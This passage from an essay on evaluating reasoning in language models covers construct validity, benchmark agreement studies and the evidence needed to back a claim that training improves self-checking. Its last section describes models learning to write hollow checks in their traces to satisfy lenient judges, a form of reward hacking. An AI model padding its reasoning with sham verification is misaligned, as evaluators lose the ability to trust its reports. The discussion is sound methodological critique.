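Papers often target context awareness, but traces rarely display it. An evaluator could write new tests, recheck the coding, or do nothing, depending on what explains the gap.

### Neglect of what is hard to score

Kargupta and colleagues think that research concentrates on abilities that are easy to quantify. As an explanation of the gaps, the argument would run as follows:

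1. Some abilities are much easier to score than others.
2. Researchers mostly choose the ones that are easy to score.
3. Models develop the abilities that researchers choose.
4. The abilities missing from traces are therefore largely the ones that researchers neglected.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second has some support from *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match and 40.7% used no other method. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that high benchmark scores bring laboratories prestige, citations and trust, which draws the field towards whatever the prominent benchmarks reward.

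However, the list of targets doesn't closely follow ease of scoring. Context awareness and conceptual processing are hard to identify in a text, but they are among the most common targets. Backward chaining is near the bottom at 9%, although Gandhi and colleagues counted it in traces. Papers on context awareness may score something simpler, such as whether an agent completes a booking. If so, ease of scoring would explain how researchers test an ability, but not which ability they choose. Researchers could test directly whether targets follow ease of scoring by having people rate how hard each of the 28 elements is to score, without seeing how many papers target it, and then comparing the ratings with the paper counts.

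The third premise is even weaker, because most of the surveyed papers did not contribute to the models whose traces the researchers coded. New tests of neglected abilities may well be worth writing, but the gap alone doesn't show that neglect caused it.

### Error in the instruments

The gap could also come largely from the measurements. This explanation requires that papers and traces were coded by different rules, that both sets of codes contain considerable error, and that the error is large enough to produce the gap. The first two premises are easy to accept, because GPT-4.1's labels for papers are probably not very reliable and the accuracy of its trace scores is unknown.

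The third premise holds for some gaps and not others. Only a consistent bias could move a share of papers by tens of points, and different meanings of "context" in papers and traces could create one. But GPT-4.1 scored people's and models' traces with the same instructions, and the scores still showed that checking falls much more in models than in people on open problems. Scoring errors could produce that result only if they affected people and models differently, and if that difference varied by type of problem. This could happen if GPT-4.1 often missed spoken checks of calculations, for example. Contrasts within one set of scores therefore deserve more trust than comparisons between papers and traces.

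### A gap that does no harm

The gap may not matter if the purpose of a reasoning model is to reach right answers and models can do that without reasoning as people do. An unfamiliar mixture of elements in their traces would then be no defect. Recent results support the idea that models can succeed without reasoning like people. Kargupta and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. On their own 30 problems, models succeeded about twice as often as people while showing slightly less context awareness.

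The argument is convincing for proofs, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can examine the finished proof regardless of how well the model tracked its goals while finding it.

The best objection is that many questions have no such check. A manager who asks whether a clinic should stop opening in the evenings can't verify the recommendation as they could a proof, so they have to judge the reasoning behind it. Models also check their work least on these problems. The failures on simple tasks that Kargupta and colleagues point to are a weaker objection now, because the studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025 and may not apply to current models.

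Even where the gap is harmless, it affects what researchers can claim. A model can be useful without checking its work, but a team needs evidence to claim that its model checks its work.

### Construct validity and its parts

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, which studies traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* distinguishes several parts of construct validity, and the table applies six of them to an invented test of self-checking.

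| Part | Question | How the test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a test of this ability? | It asks only for facts that a model can recall |
| Content validity | Does it cover every important aspect? | It has calculations but no recommendations |
| Ecological validity | Is it relevant to real settings? | Every problem comes with a warning that it contains an error |
| Predictive validity | Do scores predict later performance? | High scorers later miss as many errors as low scorers |
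| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with other tests of the same ability? | Another test of self-checking ranks the models differently |
| Discriminant validity | Do they agree less with tests of other abilities? | A vocabulary test ranks the models in the same order |

Test makers have to define a behaviour before anyone can judge whether their test covers it. Branford and Kraft use a distinction from Wallach and colleagues (2025) between a background concept, which includes everything people mean by a word, and a systematised concept, which is the one meaning chosen for a particular purpose. In everyday use, "self-checking" can mean redoing a sum or questioning a whole approach, so the makers of a self-checking test have to decide whether to measure verification, evaluation or both.

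For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts examined how often benchmark makers take such steps. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of the 445 papers with a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

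Some of these judgements are less certain than others. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (average kappa 0.524). It is harder to judge whether a definition is contested than whether a paper contains a statistical test. No definition of reasoning is accepted by everyone, so a contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, but readers need to know which one a team has chosen.

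One example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Its creators presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning and attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but it also requires arithmetic. A model that answers 45 hours to the clinic problem because it missed the words "three nurses" loses the same mark as one that reads the problem correctly but reasons badly. *Measuring what Matters* concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but asks for more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

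Disagreement between tests can be hard to interpret. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong scores on established benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. Its preferred explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. The invented-language tasks might instead test a different ability, but the paper rejects this, arguing that much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction based on meaning. That argument depends on a definition of reasoning that the makers of the other benchmarks might not share.

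### Whether tests of reasoning agree

If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks whose rankings seemed unreliable and grouped the other 48 by the ability each was meant to measure. Among capability tests, with the exception of summarization, rankings often agreed as closely across groups as within them.

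They also looked at answers to individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version that gives each model a single ability for both and another that gives it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted which held-out answers were right, using AUC, the probability that a version ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

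Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge tests and 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. A reasoning test therefore had about as much in common with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test. The gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of refusing harmless ones, which shows that the method can detect a difference where one exists.

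The reasoning group was very broad, which may explain part of this result. It included school maths, questions from the American law school admission test, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and filling in missing database entries. Many of the labels came from HELM, an earlier large-scale benchmark study.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a named ability (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Format and ability are hard to separate completely, because some formats were more common for certain abilities. For example, free answers scored by a language model were more common in refusal tests.

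One of the excluded benchmarks, bAbI, shows how an answer format can distort a score. The instructions required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions by answering "west" was marked wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52 questions.

Desai and colleagues used instructions such as "Respond only with a number" for benchmarks that score by exact match. Many models may therefore have answered without writing out any reasoning, and the rankings might differ if the models had been allowed to write it out.

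The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't account for general ability. If children aged five to fifteen took a reading test and ran a race, the older ones would tend to do better at both, even though reading and running are different abilities. Stronger models may likewise do better on every test, so similar rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests don't prove that the tests measure the same thing.

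### Separating ability from size

In the example of the children, a researcher could allow for age. Kearns (2025) does something similar with model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Earlier attempts to infer abilities from benchmark scores used factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities. Kearns found that the dominant factor in such models seems to be a stand-in for size. Scaling-law models, the alternative, predict performance well but don't allow for errors in the benchmarks.

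Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two approaches. In simplified form,

$$c = a + b\log N + u, \qquad s = \lambda c + \varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $c$ an ability, $u$ the part of the ability that size doesn't explain, $s$ a benchmark score and $\varepsilon$ measurement error. A factor model has only the second equation, so it can easily mistake size for an ability. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the combined version fitted better than factor models after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

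The useful question is then whether a model scores higher on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" than its size would predict. A higher score still needs careful interpretation, because models of the same size can differ in the amount and content of their training. The method also estimates hidden abilities entirely from benchmark scores, so it will assign the same abilities to two models that give the same answers, even if only one of them ever checks its work.

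### Right answers without the named ability

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways a model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning, including memorisation, misleading correlations and errors that cancel out. In the clinic problem, a model that misreads "three nurses each giving 14 vaccinations an hour" as "six nurses each giving 7" still gets the right answer of 15 hours.

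Practice can also change what a test measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three maths problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. On the next problem, the first model may have to search for a solution while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern, but both get the same mark for a right answer.

Nwadike and colleagues therefore propose that researchers report how much evidence supports a claim about reasoning. Accuracy alone is evidence only of performance on a task, and publishing traces without testing them adds little. Checking whether the steps are valid, preferably with a program, provides stronger evidence. They suggest reporting both the average share of valid steps per trace and the share of traces in which every step is valid. If one trace has four valid steps out of four and another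 has three out of four, the first measure is 87.5% and the second is 50%.

The effect of checking the reasoning as well as the answer varies by model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes earlier work in which answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning behind them, but in its own tests the gap was smaller for the best and largest models. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports answer scores of up to 5.8 out of 10 on 150 maths problems, and an average of 4.36 when the reasoning was also scored. The first figure is a maximum and the second an average, so they don't show how far any one model's score fell.

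Checking every step still wouldn't measure self-checking. A model that makes no mistakes can have a perfectly valid trace without looking back once.

### A claim about self-checking

Suppose a team trains a model to check its own work and reports that accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 70% to 74%. The paper's title says the method improves self-checking. The table shows two ways accuracy could have risen by this much, assuming for simplicity that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

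| | Right at first | Wrong at first, then corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 70% |
| After, if correction improved | 300 | 70 of 200 (35%) | 74% |
| After, if only first attempts improved | 340 | 30 of 160 (19%) | 74% |

In the last row, the model corrects a smaller share of its mistakes than before. The remaining mistakes may be harder to find, but that row doesn't support the paper's title. The team observed only the final column, which is the same in both cases.

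The rise in accuracy is itself uncertain. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$4 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500}+\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{500}} \approx 4 \pm 5.6$$

percentage points, so it includes zero. Comparing the two models' answers problem by problem could give a narrower interval.

The team could support its claim with five kinds of evidence:

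1. A definition of self-checking. It might count a trace as containing a check only if the model recalculates a result, tests it another way or compares it with the question.
2. The frequency of checks before and after training, on the same problems. The team should report checks per trace and per thousand words. It should also train a second copy of the model on the same problems without the new method, to show how much of the change comes from ordinary practice.
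3. A test of whether checks affect answers, such as reversing a check's result in traces with right and with wrong answers.
4. Results on problems without checkable answers. The team could ask for a plan for the clinic and state a budget in the question, then see whether the model notices when its own plan exceeds the budget. The plan as a whole has no single right answer, but this part of it is easy to check.
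5. A second annotator, preferably a person who doesn't know which traces came from the trained model. The annotator should also be independent of any judge that the team used in training.

The team should correct the annotators' agreement for chance. If two annotators each find a check in 90% of traces, they would agree on 82% by chance if they labelled independently at that rate. Observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

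A team with only accuracy figures can still usefully report that its training method may improve accuracy on these maths problems, and mention self-checking only as a possible explanation.

### Costs, and checks written for show

Collecting this evidence takes time and money. If two people each spend ten minutes on every trace in a set of 200, labelling takes about 67 hours. Editing one check in each trace to make a version where it passes and a version where it fails, then sampling five continuations of each version, takes another 2,000 runs. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors to collect answers, though they have released the data so that others can add a new benchmark with less computing. Smaller laboratories would find these demands hardest to meet, and Branford and Kraft argue that such laboratories are already at a disadvantage in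 the competition over benchmarks. Outside researchers also cannot run some tests if a company shows users only a summary of its model's reasoning.

Evaluating self-checking in stages would reduce the work. A paper whose main claim is higher accuracy doesn't need to study self-checking. A team that makes a claim about self-checking could first count the checks in a small sample of traces, then test their effect only if their frequency has changed.

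A more serious objection is that models may write more checks in their traces without actually checking more. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as sharing this problem, because optimising either can separate it from what it is supposed to represent. If reviewers expect papers to report more frequent checks, teams have a reason to train models to write them. A model can satisfy a lenient judge by adding "yes, 45 hours is correct", and some self-checks in existing traces seem to have almost no effect on the answer.

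Testing whether checks affect answers makes this harder, but a team could also train a model to pass that test. A model rewarded for reconsidering whenever a check fails might learn to abandon its answer each time its trace contains "something is wrong", even when the answer is right, so the test needs right answers as well as wrong ones. Nwadike and colleagues point to training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps and report gains on school maths. Those gains are encouraging, but a model whose answers depend on its checks can still be bad at finding mistakes.

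A team can lower the risk by keeping its final measure out of training. For example, it could reward only right answers during training, then test whether the model's checks find planted errors of a kind absent from its training. Some risk would remain, because the team could still try many versions of the model and publish the one that did best. Errors written by another group after training would give a fairer result.
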